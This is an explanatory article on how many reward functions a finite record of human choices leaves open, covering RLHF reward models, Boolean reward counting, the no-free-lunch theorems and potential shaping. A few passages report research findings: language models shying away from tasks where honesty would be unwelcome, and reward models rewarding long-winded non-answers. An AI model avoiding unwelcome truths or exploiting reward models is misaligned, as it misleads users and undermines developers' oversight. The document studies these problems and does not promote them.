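# How many reward functions a finite record of choices leaves open

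## Reward functions, binary features and records of choices

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a value. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In chess, the rule can simply give a win 1, a draw a half and a loss 0. For most of what people want from a machine, nobody can write the rule down, so researchers try to infer it by looking for a reward function that would account for somebody's choices. Many different reward functions usually account for the same choices. The number depends on how much behaviour the observer has seen, and it grows doubly exponentially with the number of properties of an outcome that might matter.

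This kind of inference is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They saw it as a way to acquire a skill from an expert and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Economists have worked on much the same problem under another name. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers and wants to recover what the workers care about, and a health researcher who wants to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit. Both have a fixed log of decisions that does not include the reward.

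### Learning what people want

The modern version of the method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They noted that people can easily recognise when a task like scrambling an egg is done well, but it is very hard to express the task as a formula over a robot's sensors. Demonstrations help only where a person can perform the task, and nobody can demonstrate how a many-jointed robot with a non-human body should move. So they showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. In some domains people found this easier than giving scores. A program fitted a reward function to the answers while the simulated robot learned to maximise it, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a backflip.

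Developers of language models do something similar with text. A person sees two replies to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The function that developers fit to many such pairs is a reward model. The most common type, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, gives each reply a score r and converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

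P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a reply that scores 2 points higher than the other has about an 88% chance. Fitting means adjusting the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as well as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce replies that score highly.

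A reward model is needed because there is no real reward to use instead. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that when a model writes text, the text so far, the words it could add, and the effect of adding one are all known. The reward is the only part of the decision problem that is missing, and it has to come from data about people.

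### Working out what a trained system values

The same inference can be applied to an AI system. Training gives the system tendencies that nobody explicitly wrote into it, and an outsider who wants to know its goals must rely mostly on its behaviour.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used a known reward to train two small language models to avoid toxic text, then tried to recover that reward by comparing each model's outputs before and after the training. The recovered reward predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy. They could check the result only because they had the original reward, which an auditor of somebody else's model may not have. In a follow-up, *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) objected to reporting a single best guess, since many rewards explain the same behaviour. Their method keeps a probability distribution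 over reward functions, and its width measures how much the behaviour leaves open about the reward.

Other researchers study choices directly. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 language models pairs of tasks and had each model pick one and then do it. They then estimated which properties of a task influenced the picks. One property was whether an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Questions high on this property scored about 310 points lower on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, so a model would pick one about one time in seven over an otherwise identical question at the reference level. "Values" here means only dispositions to choose, and Wang and colleagues set aside whether the models are conscious or feel anything.

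### Features, profiles and candidates

In a simple example, an assistant answers a question, and three things about the reply might matter: whether it is accurate, whether it is polite, and whether it cites a source. Each of these is a *feature*, a yes/no property of an outcome. Real training pipelines use something similar. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes "reward rubrics", in which developers list the properties they want, score each reply on every one, and combine the scores into a reward.

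A *profile* is an assignment of yes or no to every feature. Three features give eight profiles, each written here as three digits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Profile | Accurate | Polite | Cites a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | yes | yes | yes |
| 110 | yes | yes | no |
| 101 | yes | no | yes |
| 100 | yes | no | no |
| 011 | no | yes | yes |
| 010 | no | yes | no |
| 001 | no | no | yes |
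| 000 | no | no | no |

Suppose somebody asks for the capital of Australia. The reply "Glad to help, it's Canberra" has profile 110, and "Glad to help, it's Sydney, according to the national atlas" has profile 011.

The reward functions in this example depend only on the profile, so two replies with profile 110 get the same value even if one is ten times longer. If length matters to people, it needs its own feature. Treating features as yes/no facts is also a simplification, because a reply can be half accurate and labellers disagree. When Wang and colleagues had their 20 models label questions on 15 features, agreement was only moderate (0.57 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

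A *Boolean reward* is a reward function with two values, good (1) and bad (0). An example is "good if the reply is accurate and polite". The name comes from Boolean functions in mathematics, which have yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. Two values are cruder than the continuous scores of an ordinary reward model, but still realistic. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from answers labelled 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The practical advantage of Boolean rewards is that there are finitely many, so we can count them.

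The *record* is the finite set of observed choices or judgements from which somebody infers the reward, and a *candidate* is any reward function consistent with the record. Suppose the record holds only a judgement that a 010 reply was bad. "Good if polite" is ruled out, but "good if accurate" and "good if it cites a source" are still candidates. *Underdetermination* means that more than one candidate remains.

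### Judgements, choices and courses of action

Entries in a record come in different kinds, and they do not all carry the same information.

The simplest kind of record is a direct judgement. Somebody calls a reply good or bad, which settles the value of that reply's profile.

How much a choice between two outcomes reveals about the reward depends on which options the person had. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed reading all human feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the chosen option must have at least as much reward as every alternative. If a person picks a 110 reply over a 011 reply, this excludes only the Boolean rewards that make 011 good and 110 bad. The person may have thought both were fine, or disliked both and had to pick one. If the person could also have called it a tie, as the raters in Christiano and colleagues' experiments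 could, a clear preference is far more informative, because it means that the chosen reply is good and the rejected one bad.

The last kind of entry is a course of action over time, such as a driver's route or an editor's hour of work on a reply. Jeon and colleagues treat such a demonstration as a choice among everything the person could have done instead. Their example is a robot crossing a room, with three features: going on the rug, getting the rug dirty, and reaching the goal. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug, the observer can exclude rewards that favour going on the rug but learns nothing about the goal. A demonstrated path excludes those rewards and also the ones that make reaching the goal bad, because some of the alternatives don't reach it. However, nobody sees the alternatives, so the observer has to guess them, and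 a wrong guess leads to a wrong inference about the reward.

Time adds a further complication, because people put up with one step for the sake of a later one. The standard treatment, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, also use, adds up the rewards of all the steps and shrinks later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

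G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an assistant that asks a clarifying question (worth 0) and then gives a good reply (worth 1) collects 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. An assistant that immediately gives a bad reply and stops collects 0. An observer who recorded only the first step would see a choice between two steps worth 0 each, and might wrongly conclude that someone values clarifying questions for their own sake.

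People also make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, and Jeon and colleagues model people as more likely, but not certain, to pick better options. Under assumptions like these, an entry in the record can make a reward function less probable but never rules it out. The definition of a candidate makes the simpler assumption that the person always picks a best option and the record contains no errors.

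### How many remain, and when it matters

How many reward functions fit a given record of choices, and does it matter which of them is right? Ng and Russell called the existence of a large set of fitting reward functions a "key issue" and named it degeneracy. Skalse and colleagues showed that some of this ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. A finite record adds another kind of ambiguity because some cases have never come up.

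Suppose raters have judged four kinds of reply. As it happened, every accurate reply they saw cited a source and every inaccurate one did not. Several candidates fit, among them these two:

| Profile | Record | Good if accurate | Good if it cites a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | good | good | good |
| 101 | good | good | good |
| 010 | bad | bad | bad |
| 000 | bad | bad | bad |
| 110 | no entry | good | bad |
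| 011 | no entry | bad | good |

Now the assistant has two drafts about the capital of Australia, the Canberra reply without a source (110) and the Sydney reply with its invented citation (011). It should send the Canberra reply under the accuracy rule and the Sydney reply under the source rule. The source rule matches every choice in the record, but a system trained on that rule would still send people false answers with citations.

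If the assistant also has a third draft that is blunt but correct and properly sourced (101), both rules rate it good, so the assistant can send it without anyone finding out which rule is right. More generally, Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity does no harm when all the compatible rewards lead to the same outcome in the application at hand. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, turn this into a decision rule. The assistant acts if some action is acceptable under every admissible preference, and asks if each possible preference could be satisfied but no single action satisfies them all. In their example, a group is choosing an apartment with one comparison unresolved. If the same apartment comes out best either way, the assistant doesn't need to ask. Language models have trouble with this. Of the 321 decisions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got wrong in their main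 test, 303 were on tasks where it already had enough information to act.

The number of reward functions left open does not by itself measure the danger. Many can remain that all rank the same reply highest, but even two are enough to cause trouble if they rank different replies highest.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained sets of 25 reward models. The models in each set were trained on the same data and differed only in the random seeds used in training. On familiar examples, they performed almost equally well. In one set, accuracy at predicting which of two summaries people preferred averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each model picked the best of 16 new replies, two models from different rounds of pretraining (the initial training on general text) disagreed more than half the time. These models are not candidates in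 the strict sense, since a model that is right 71% of the time does not fit every entry. Near-ties among similar replies could account for the different picks, but they would not so easily explain why models with different pretraining also rated the winner markedly lower than the model that picked it did.

Training a language model against a reward model tends to make such splits more common, because it moves the language model towards replies that were rare in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the reward model may have to extrapolate there. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining the scores of several reward models helped only up to a point, since some long-winded replies that failed to answer the question got high scores from every model in the group. An action that every surviving candidate favours is safe only if the candidates consulted include the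 right reward function.

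## Counting the candidate rewards and subtracting what a record settles

It takes two steps to count the Boolean rewards on n features. Each feature is either present or absent, so n features have 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^n possible profiles. A Boolean reward then labels every profile good or bad, and the label on one profile puts no limit on the label of another. That gives another product of 2s, this time with one factor for each profile:

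number of Boolean rewards = 2^(2^n)

With accuracy as the only feature, there are two profiles and four rewards: "good if accurate", "good if inaccurate", "always good" and "always bad". With accuracy, politeness and sources, there are eight profiles and 2^8 = 256 rewards.

| Features (n) | Profiles (2^n) | Boolean rewards (2^(2^n)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
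| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 7 | 128 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |

Each new feature squares the count. If the length of a reply also matters, a reward on the four features consists of two rewards on the original three, one for short replies and one for long ones. Each of the two can be any of the 256, so there are 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible rewards.

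Most of these 256 rewards are ones nobody would hold, but each counts equally with "good if accurate". One of them makes a reply good if it has an odd number of the three features, so a polite falsehood without a source is good and a polite, accurate reply without a source is bad.

### The free Boolean algebra

This collection is the free Boolean algebra on n generators. A Boolean algebra is a set of statements that can be combined with "and", "or" and "not", where statements that are true in exactly the same cases count as one. The generators are the starting statements, here the features. The *atoms* are the most specific statements that are not contradictions, here the profiles. "Accurate, polite and without a source" is the atom 110. Every other statement is a list of atoms joined by "or". "Accurate", for instance, means 111 or 110 or 101 or 100.

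So a statement picks out a set of profiles, and a Boolean reward does the same when it labels some profiles good. The words "and", "or" and "not" are therefore enough to express all 256 rewards. Phrasings that label the same profiles good count as one reward, so "good if accurate or impolite" and "bad if inaccurate and polite" are counted once.

"Free" means that the generators have no logical relations among them, so every profile, or combination of yes and no, is possible. "Cites a source" and "cites a book" are not free, because no reply can cite a book without citing a source. Dependent features like these lower the count. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* gives an example of a Boolean algebra that has atoms but is not generated by a list of free features. A die can land in six ways, so there are six atoms and 2^6 = 64 predicates about how it lands.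 Because six is not a power of 2, no set of independent yes/no features has exactly these six profiles.

The double exponential is useful for getting a machine to do many tasks. In *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) taught a simulated agent two base tasks in a grid of four rooms, going to either top room and going to either left room. By combining what it had learned with "and", "or" and "not", the agent could perform new tasks without more training, such as going to a room that is at the top or on the left but not both. K base tasks yield 2^(2^K) composite tasks this way, compared with 2^K − 1 using "or" alone, so two base tasks yield 16 instead of three. The exact result requires final rewards to take only two values and every move to have a predictable effect.

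Having 16 possible tasks makes it harder for an observer to tell which one the agent is pursuing. If the agent starts in the top-left room and stays there, and we assume it has any goal at all, the observer can conclude that this room is a goal, but eight of the 16 tasks still fit.

### Subtracting direct judgements

A direct judgement fixes the label on one profile, and exactly half of the rewards have that label. Judgements of k different profiles therefore leave

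2^(2^n) / 2^k = 2^(2^n − k)

candidates. A second judgement of the same profile removes nothing. A thousand raters who all approve of polite, accurate replies with sources have together supplied one entry's worth of information. (Repeats would help if raters made mistakes.)

The earlier record, in which raters called 111 and 101 replies good and 010 and 000 replies bad, leaves four labels open, so there are 2^4 = 16 candidates. Four of these ignore politeness: "good if accurate", "good if sourced", "good if accurate and sourced" and "good if accurate or sourced". The other twelve depend on politeness, for example "good if accurate and either polite or sourced".

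Of the 16 candidates, four favour the Canberra reply (110), four favour the Sydney reply (011), four rate both replies good, and four rate both bad.

The number of candidates left also depends on which features the observer lists. Suppose one observer lists only accuracy and politeness, and another lists only politeness and sources. Each list gives four profiles, and the record happens to cover all four in both cases, so exactly one candidate fits for each observer. The first concludes "good if accurate" and the second concludes "good if it cites a source". At least one of them is wrong, but neither can discover this by counting, since the count rises to 16 only when all three features are listed.

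The same thing can happen at any size. Suppose a record settles every profile on n features, and then somebody points out another feature that might matter. If the raters saw each old profile with only one value of the new feature, the number of candidates goes from 1 to

2^(2^(n+1) − 2^n) = 2^(2^n)

which is as many as there were on the old list before anybody had judged anything.

### Subtracting choices

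Choices between two replies usually rule out fewer candidates. Before any entry, there are four ways to label a pair of profiles x and y, and the number left afterwards depends on which answers the person could give. The table shows the information in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates, for pairs in which neither profile has appeared in the record before.

| Entry | Labels still possible for x and y | Share of candidates left | Information |
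|---|---|---|---|
| x judged good | good/good, good/bad | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| x picked over y, with no option to call a tie | good/good, good/bad, bad/bad | 3/4 | 0.415 bits |
| x and y declared a tie | good/good, bad/bad | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| x picked over y, when a tie was an option | good/bad | 1/4 | 2 bits |

The figure 0.415 is the base-2 logarithm of 4/3. With three features, four forced choices on separate pairs cover all eight profiles but leave 3^4 = 81 of the 256 rewards, while four direct judgements leave 16. If the raters in those four choices could have called a tie and never did, only one reward is left, so the wording of the questions can matter more than their number.

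When choices overlap, their effects no longer multiply. Three profiles have eight possible labellings. Picking x over y and x over z leaves 5 of them, while picking x over y and y over z leaves 4. If the effects multiplied, any two forced choices would leave 8 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 4.5. Adding x over z to the second pair rules out no more labellings, because it follows from the other two choices.

There is a simple formula when the choices arrange the profiles in separate chains, with each profile picked over the next. In a chain, the good profiles must come first, and the only open question is where they stop. A chain of ℓ profiles therefore has ℓ + 1 possible labellings, and the total is the product over all the chains:

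(ℓ₁ + 1) × (ℓ₂ + 1) × (ℓ₃ + 1) × …

*Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2^n* (Oka, 2026) uses this product as an upper limit when further comparisons link the chains. The product also covers the examples so far. Eight profiles that nobody has compared are eight chains of length 1, which gives 2^8 = 256. Four separate pairs are four chains of length 2, which gives 3^4 = 81.

A full ranking of the eight profiles is one chain of length 8, so it leaves 9 candidates. As few as seven choices can produce it, if each is between neighbours in the ranking. For ten features, a full ranking leaves 1,025 of the roughly 1.8 × 10^308 rewards. "Always good" and "always bad" both remain, because forced choices never show where good ends and bad begins. Direct judgements can show this if we ask whether a profile near the middle of the ranking is good or bad, then repeat the question near the middle of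 whatever part remains open. For the eight profiles, this identifies one of the nine candidates in at most four judgements.

### How far any set of questions can go

An observer might learn more from questions other than "Is this reply good?" and "Which of these two is better?" The observer could ask whether politeness ever makes a difference, or whether more than half of all profiles are good, and could choose each question based on the earlier answers. A short argument shows that there is still a limit to what the answers can settle.

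T yes/no answers can come out in at most 2^T different ways, because each question at most doubles the number of possible sequences. Every one of the 2^(2^n) rewards fits at least one of those sequences. If we share the rewards out among the sequences, the average sequence gets at least 2^(2^n) / 2^T of them, and some sequence must get at least the average. So for any plan of questioning there is some record that leaves at least

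2^(2^n − T)

candidates. Mathematicians call this the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole has several pigeons in it.

This limit applies to the worst case. Someone who asks "Is your reward exactly 'good if accurate'?" and hears "yes" has identified the reward after one question, but a "no" leaves 255 candidates. Direct judgements of T different profiles always leave exactly 2^(2^n − T) candidates, so no other set of T yes-or-no questions can guarantee fewer.

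An observer needs at least 2^n yes/no answers to guarantee a single candidate, where n is the number of features. That is 8 answers for three features, 1,024 for ten, slightly over a million for twenty, and slightly over a billion for thirty. A rater who answered one question every ten seconds, day and night, would need about 340 years for thirty features. Christiano and colleagues trained a backflip with an hour of answers, which is consistent with this limit because they needed a reward that worked for only one task and their program did not treat every possible reward as equally plausible.

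Answers with more options can carry more information. If each entry is a choice among M options, T entries can come out in up to M^T ways, so picking the best of eight replies can carry as much information as three yes/no answers. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) describe an extreme case in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, a follow-up to the four-rooms work. A task there is the set of goals that give the higher reward, so G goals make 2^G tasks. They prove that some environments involving chance have a different best action for each of the 2^G − 1 tasks with at least one goal. Someone who understood such an environment could identify all the goals in a task from one best action. This requires the agent to have at least as many actions as there are tasks to tell apart.

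### Profiles absent from the record

A record repeatedly halves the number of candidates, but if every candidate counts equally, it doesn't make any label more likely on profiles nobody has judged.

Take the record with four judgements and the profile 110, which is not in it. Pick any candidate that makes 110 good, and change that one label to bad. The result fits the record just as well, because no entry involves 110. Every candidate has exactly one such partner, so the 16 split into 8 that make 110 good and 8 that make it bad. The argument works for any profile absent from the record, whether the entries are judgements or choices. (A profile that appears in a forced choice is a different matter. If that choice is the only entry for both profiles, the one picked is good in two thirds of the remaining candidates and the other is good in one third.)

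Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, state the general rule for any number of labels. Suppose raters give one to five stars instead of calling replies good or bad. There are then 5^8 = 390,625 reward functions on the eight profiles, and four ratings leave 5^4 = 625. On any unrated profile, exactly 125 of these give each number of stars. Someone who starts by treating all the functions as equally probable therefore still assigns each rating of that profile a probability of 1/5 after seeing the record.

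An example from Ebtekar and his co-authors makes the result feel less reasonable. A function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions (19^16) fit these three observations, and exactly one in nineteen of them returns 0 for 0, as most people would expect. Ebtekar and his co-authors also give a formula that fits all three points but returns 9 for 0. Any reason to prefer a function that returns 0 over this one has to come from outside the data.

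### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969 Satosi Watanabe used the same kind of counting to prove that all pairs of different things are equally alike if similarity is measured, as seems natural, by the number of predicates true of both. He named this the theorem of the ugly duckling because, on that measure, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) gives a one-line proof in terms of sets. If there are N objects and every set of objects counts as a predicate, then 2^(N − 2) predicates are true of both members of any given pair. In the running example, the objects are the eight profiles and the predicates are the 256 Boolean rewards. Profiles 111 and 110 differ only in whether the reply cites a source, while 111 and 000 differ in every feature. Fixing the labels of two profiles leaves the other six labels free, so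 2^6 = 64 rewards make 111 and 110 both good, and 64 make 111 and 000 both good. A rater's approval of 111 therefore offers no more support for 110 than for 000.

The theorem assumes that every set of profiles counts as a predicate and that all predicates count equally. It doesn't need a record, a learner or any probabilities. Blumson finds the conclusion absurd and looks for an assumption to drop. Blumson first tries keeping only the predicates that are true of some actual thing, but two different things still share one third of the properties that at least one of them has. Keeping only the atoms goes too far the other way, since then no two different things share any property. Blumson ends up weighting properties by how natural or important they are. Imafuku also uses weights, but bases them on the length of the shortest computer program that picks out the set.

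The features themselves don't show which rewards are natural, because how simple a rule looks depends on which features describe the replies. "Good if polite" mentions one feature and the odd-number rule mentions three, but somebody could describe the same replies with different features. Call a reply "matched" if it is both accurate and polite, or neither. A reply is then polite exactly when it is both accurate and matched, or neither, so "matched" can replace "polite" in the list of features. With these features, "good if matched" is a simple rule and "good if polite" is a compound one. The replacement renames the eight profiles but leaves them and the 256 rewards otherwise unchanged.

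The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point with the invented colour word "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two words imply different predictions about later ones. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling and the grue emerald. Counting the rewards gives no reason to prefer "polite" to "matched", though that preference may be sensible.

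### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, apply this kind of counting to learning methods. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a case the same size as the running example. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds of bowl and 256 ways to divide them into tasty and not tasty. After someone has tasted six kinds, four of the 256 ways still fit the results.

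A learning method must now predict the two untasted kinds. Whatever it predicts, both predictions are right under one of the four remaining rules, one is right under two of them, and neither is right under the last. The average error is therefore one half for every method, even one that always predicts the opposite of what the pattern suggests. Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". He extended this to cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several models on data held back from training and keeping the best one. Averaged over all possible truths, this does no better than keeping the worst one.

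Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion. They argue that Wolpert never justified giving every possible truth the same weight in the average. They cite an earlier analysis by Rao and colleagues, who described such a world as one "in which learning is impossible". If every label is an independent coin toss, past labels don't help predict new ones.

Counting short descriptions shows that a typical candidate reward has very little pattern. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) bounds the share of all strings of zeros and ones that a short program can produce. A Boolean reward on ten features is a string of 1,024 binary labels. By that bound, at most one such reward in 2^99 has a program at least 100 bits shorter than the string. Rewards that a person could state in a sentence are a tiny minority, so equal weighting gives them almost no influence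 on the average.

The theorems also require equal penalties for the two kinds of mistake. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives symmetry of the loss function, which sets the penalty for each error, as one of the conditions for the result. Suppose the penalty is 3 for sending a bad reply and 1 for withholding a good one. On an unseen profile, half of the candidates rate the reply good and half rate it bad, so the average penalty is 1.5 for always guessing "good" and 0.5 for always guessing "bad". The methods are no longer equivalent, although the record still gives no information about the profile. An assistant can therefore have a good reason to be cautious without knowing anything about which reward is right.

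Equal weighting also prevents an assistant from using what it learns about some users to predict the rewards of others. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that if all ways of assigning rewards to users count equally, then knowing everything about the first thousand users leaves each of the 256 rewards equally likely for the next one. They make the same argument about evolution. If every possible rule for responding to the surroundings were equally common among creatures at the start, those that survived three days of tests would do no better than chance on the fourth. Learning from experience works only if the starting weights are unequal.

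Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker claim that doesn't depend on equal weights. For any method that uses only the data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such method does well. A reward learner that always ranks "good if accurate" above "good if it cites a source" will fail with someone who cares only about sources. Every such method must therefore favour some rewards over others, and its success depends on whether those are the right ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recommend that a method take its assumptions as an explicit input, alongside the data. We can then judge separately whether the method uses those assumptions well and whether they suit the case.

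### Graded rewards and rankings

With continuous scores instead of two values, there are infinitely many reward functions on eight profiles, so counting them is no use. However, when somebody picks between two certain outcomes, only the order of the scores matters. The orders can be counted. If no two profiles have the same score, there are

(2^n)! = 2^n × (2^n − 1) × … × 2 × 1

strict rankings. For three features this is 8! = 40,320. If ties are possible the number rises to 545,835.

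Each comparison between two profiles has two outcomes, so the pigeonhole argument applies here as well. Fifteen comparisons can come out in 32,768 ways, fewer than 40,320, so the worst case needs at least 16.

| Features | Profiles | Strict rankings | Worst-case comparisons (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | about 2.1 × 10^13 | 45 |
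| 10 | 1,024 | about 5.4 × 10^2639 | 8,770 |

For ten features, a ranking contains about 8,770 bits of information, while a Boolean reward contains 1,024. Learning how somebody orders everything therefore takes much more data than learning what they find acceptable.

A partial record of comparisons leaves open every ranking that agrees with it. Mathematicians call the record a partial order, or *poset*, and the rankings that agree with it its *linear extensions*. With eight options, one comparison halves the number of possible rankings from 40,320 to 20,160. Four comparisons on pairs that share no options leave 40,320 / 2^4 = 2,520.

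Rankings allow some inference beyond the pairs in the record, even when all rankings have equal weight. Suppose the only entry is that a person prefers 111 to 110. Then 101 can rank above both, between them or below both. In two of these three cases, 111 ranks above 101, so the probability that the person also prefers 111 to 101 is 2/3. A profile that has won once is more likely to be high in the ranking. For two profiles that have never appeared in the record, the probability that one is preferred to the other stays at 50%.

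*Counting linear extensions of restricted posets* (Dittmer and Pak, 2018) is mainly motivated by the question of how likely other comparisons are, given partial information about preferences. An exact answer requires counting linear extensions, which is hard. Brightwell and Winkler showed in 1991 that the problem is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows such a method. Dittmer and Pak proved that the problem is just as hard for posets of height two, which correspond to very simple records of preferences in which no item that won one comparison ever lost another.

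The standard exact method builds rankings one item at a time and keeps track of which items it has placed. N items can form 2^N such sets, so the running time grows roughly as 2^N. In 2013 Mikko Koivisto asked whether any method could do better for every poset. Progress followed on special cases. *Exact exponential algorithms for two poset problems* (2019) reached about 1.817^N for posets of dimension two, whose items can be drawn as points in a plane so that one ranks above another if it is both higher and further right. In 2026 Oka settled the general question with a method, developed with help from Claude Opus 5 and ChatGPT, that takes about 1.791^N steps. It saves work by grouping items that face the same remaining constraints and recording only how many are in each group.

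Here N is the number of profiles, which grows exponentially with the number of features. With five features there are 32 profiles, and the improvement reduces the number of steps from about 4.3 billion to about 126 million, ignoring slower-growing factors. With ten features it reduces the number from about 10^308 to about 10^259, which makes no practical difference.

Approximate answers are much easier to get. *Linear extensions of finite posets* (2023) explains that approximate counting is closely related to drawing linear extensions at random. A program can start with any ranking that fits the record, pick two neighbours at random, swap them if the record allows it, and repeat. After enough swaps, the result is close to a random draw from all the rankings that fit the record. To estimate the chance that somebody prefers one reply to another, the program draws many rankings and checks how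 often the first reply ranks higher.

A Boolean reward fits a record of forced choices if, whenever a rejected profile is good, the profile picked over it is good too. Counting the rewards that meet this condition is the same as counting the order ideals of a poset. Dittmer and Pak note that this problem is #P-complete, like counting rankings, but has no comparable approximation method. The chain formula still gives an upper limit on the number of candidates.

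## Differences between rewards that no record of choices reveals

The rewards "always good" and "always bad" lead to the same choices between replies, because each rates all replies equally. The 256 Boolean rewards on accuracy, politeness and sources therefore produce only 255 patterns of preference. Graded rewards overlap much more. There are 390,625 ways to give the eight profiles one to five stars, but they produce only 172,875 different orders, including those with ties.

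The count overstates the uncertainty where different rewards lead to the same behaviour. It can also understate the uncertainty, because the subtraction rules assume that a person always picks a best option. If the observer doesn't know how the person gets from a reward to a choice, the same behaviour could come from different ways of choosing, and many more explanations fit the record.

### Potential shaping and scaling

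Rewards that look quite different can agree about every course of action. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to construct them, *potential shaping*:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before a step, s′ is the situation after it, and γ is the discount factor. The potential Φ can give each situation any number, except that it must give 0 to a situation in which the process has ended.

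Suppose an assistant maintains a help article that either has a source or doesn't. At each step it can add the source, remove it, or leave the article alone. The reward R gives 1 for every step that ends with the article having a source. Let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 20 for an article with a source and 0 for one without.

| Step | R | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it without a source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
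| Add a source | 1 | 18 | 19 |
| Keep the source | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Remove the source | 0 | −20 | −20 |

Under R, having a source is good. Under R′, adding one is very good, but there is a small charge for every step on which it stays. Both rewards still put the assistant's plans in the same order:

| Start | Plan | Total under R | Total under R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source | Add one and keep it | 10 | 10 |
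| No source | Never add one | 0 | 0 |
| Source | Keep it | 10 | −10 |
| Source | Remove it, then restore it and keep it | 9 | −11 |
| Source | Remove it for good | 0 | −20 |

From a given start, the two totals always differ by the same amount. Adding up the extra terms along a course of action shows why:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every later potential is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. Only the potential of the starting situation remains, and the assistant's actions can't change it.

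Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the order of plans either. For example, a person ranks plans the same way if all their rewards double, so that a sourced article is worth 2 per step instead of 1. The scale does matter for adding up different people's rewards.

### What each kind of record leaves open

Skalse and colleagues compare kinds of data by imagining an unlimited supply of each. They group rewards that would produce exactly the same data. For each use, they also group rewards that lead to the same result. The data are good enough for a use if any two rewards that produce the same data also lead to the same result.

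For example, the assistant has to choose between the Canberra reply (110) and the Sydney reply (011). Of the 256 rewards, 64 are higher for Canberra, 64 are higher for Sydney and 128 are equal for both. One question that allows a tie as an answer separates these three groups. At least 64 candidates remain after the answer, but the assistant needs no more information for this decision.

Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions remain possible even with unlimited data on behaviour over time. In the table, "graded errors" means that mistakes become rarer as the gap in value between the options grows, as in the formula for reward models.

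| What the observer sees | What stays open |
|---|---|
| The total reward of every course of action | Shaping with a potential of 0 at every starting point |
| Choices between courses of action, with graded errors | Shaping with the same potential at every starting point |
| Error-free choices between gambles on courses of action | The same, and positive scaling |
| How the person acts, with graded errors | Any shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action |
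| How the person acts, without errors | Any change that keeps the same actions best |

Moving reward between an action's possible results can leave the action's average reward unchanged. Suppose a search tool finds a source half the time. One reward function gives 1 for a successful search and 0 for a failed one, and another gives 0 for success and 1 for failure. Searching is worth 0.5 on average under both, so we cannot tell from a person's decisions to search which one they have. Asking the person to compare a successful search with a failed one would distinguish the two.

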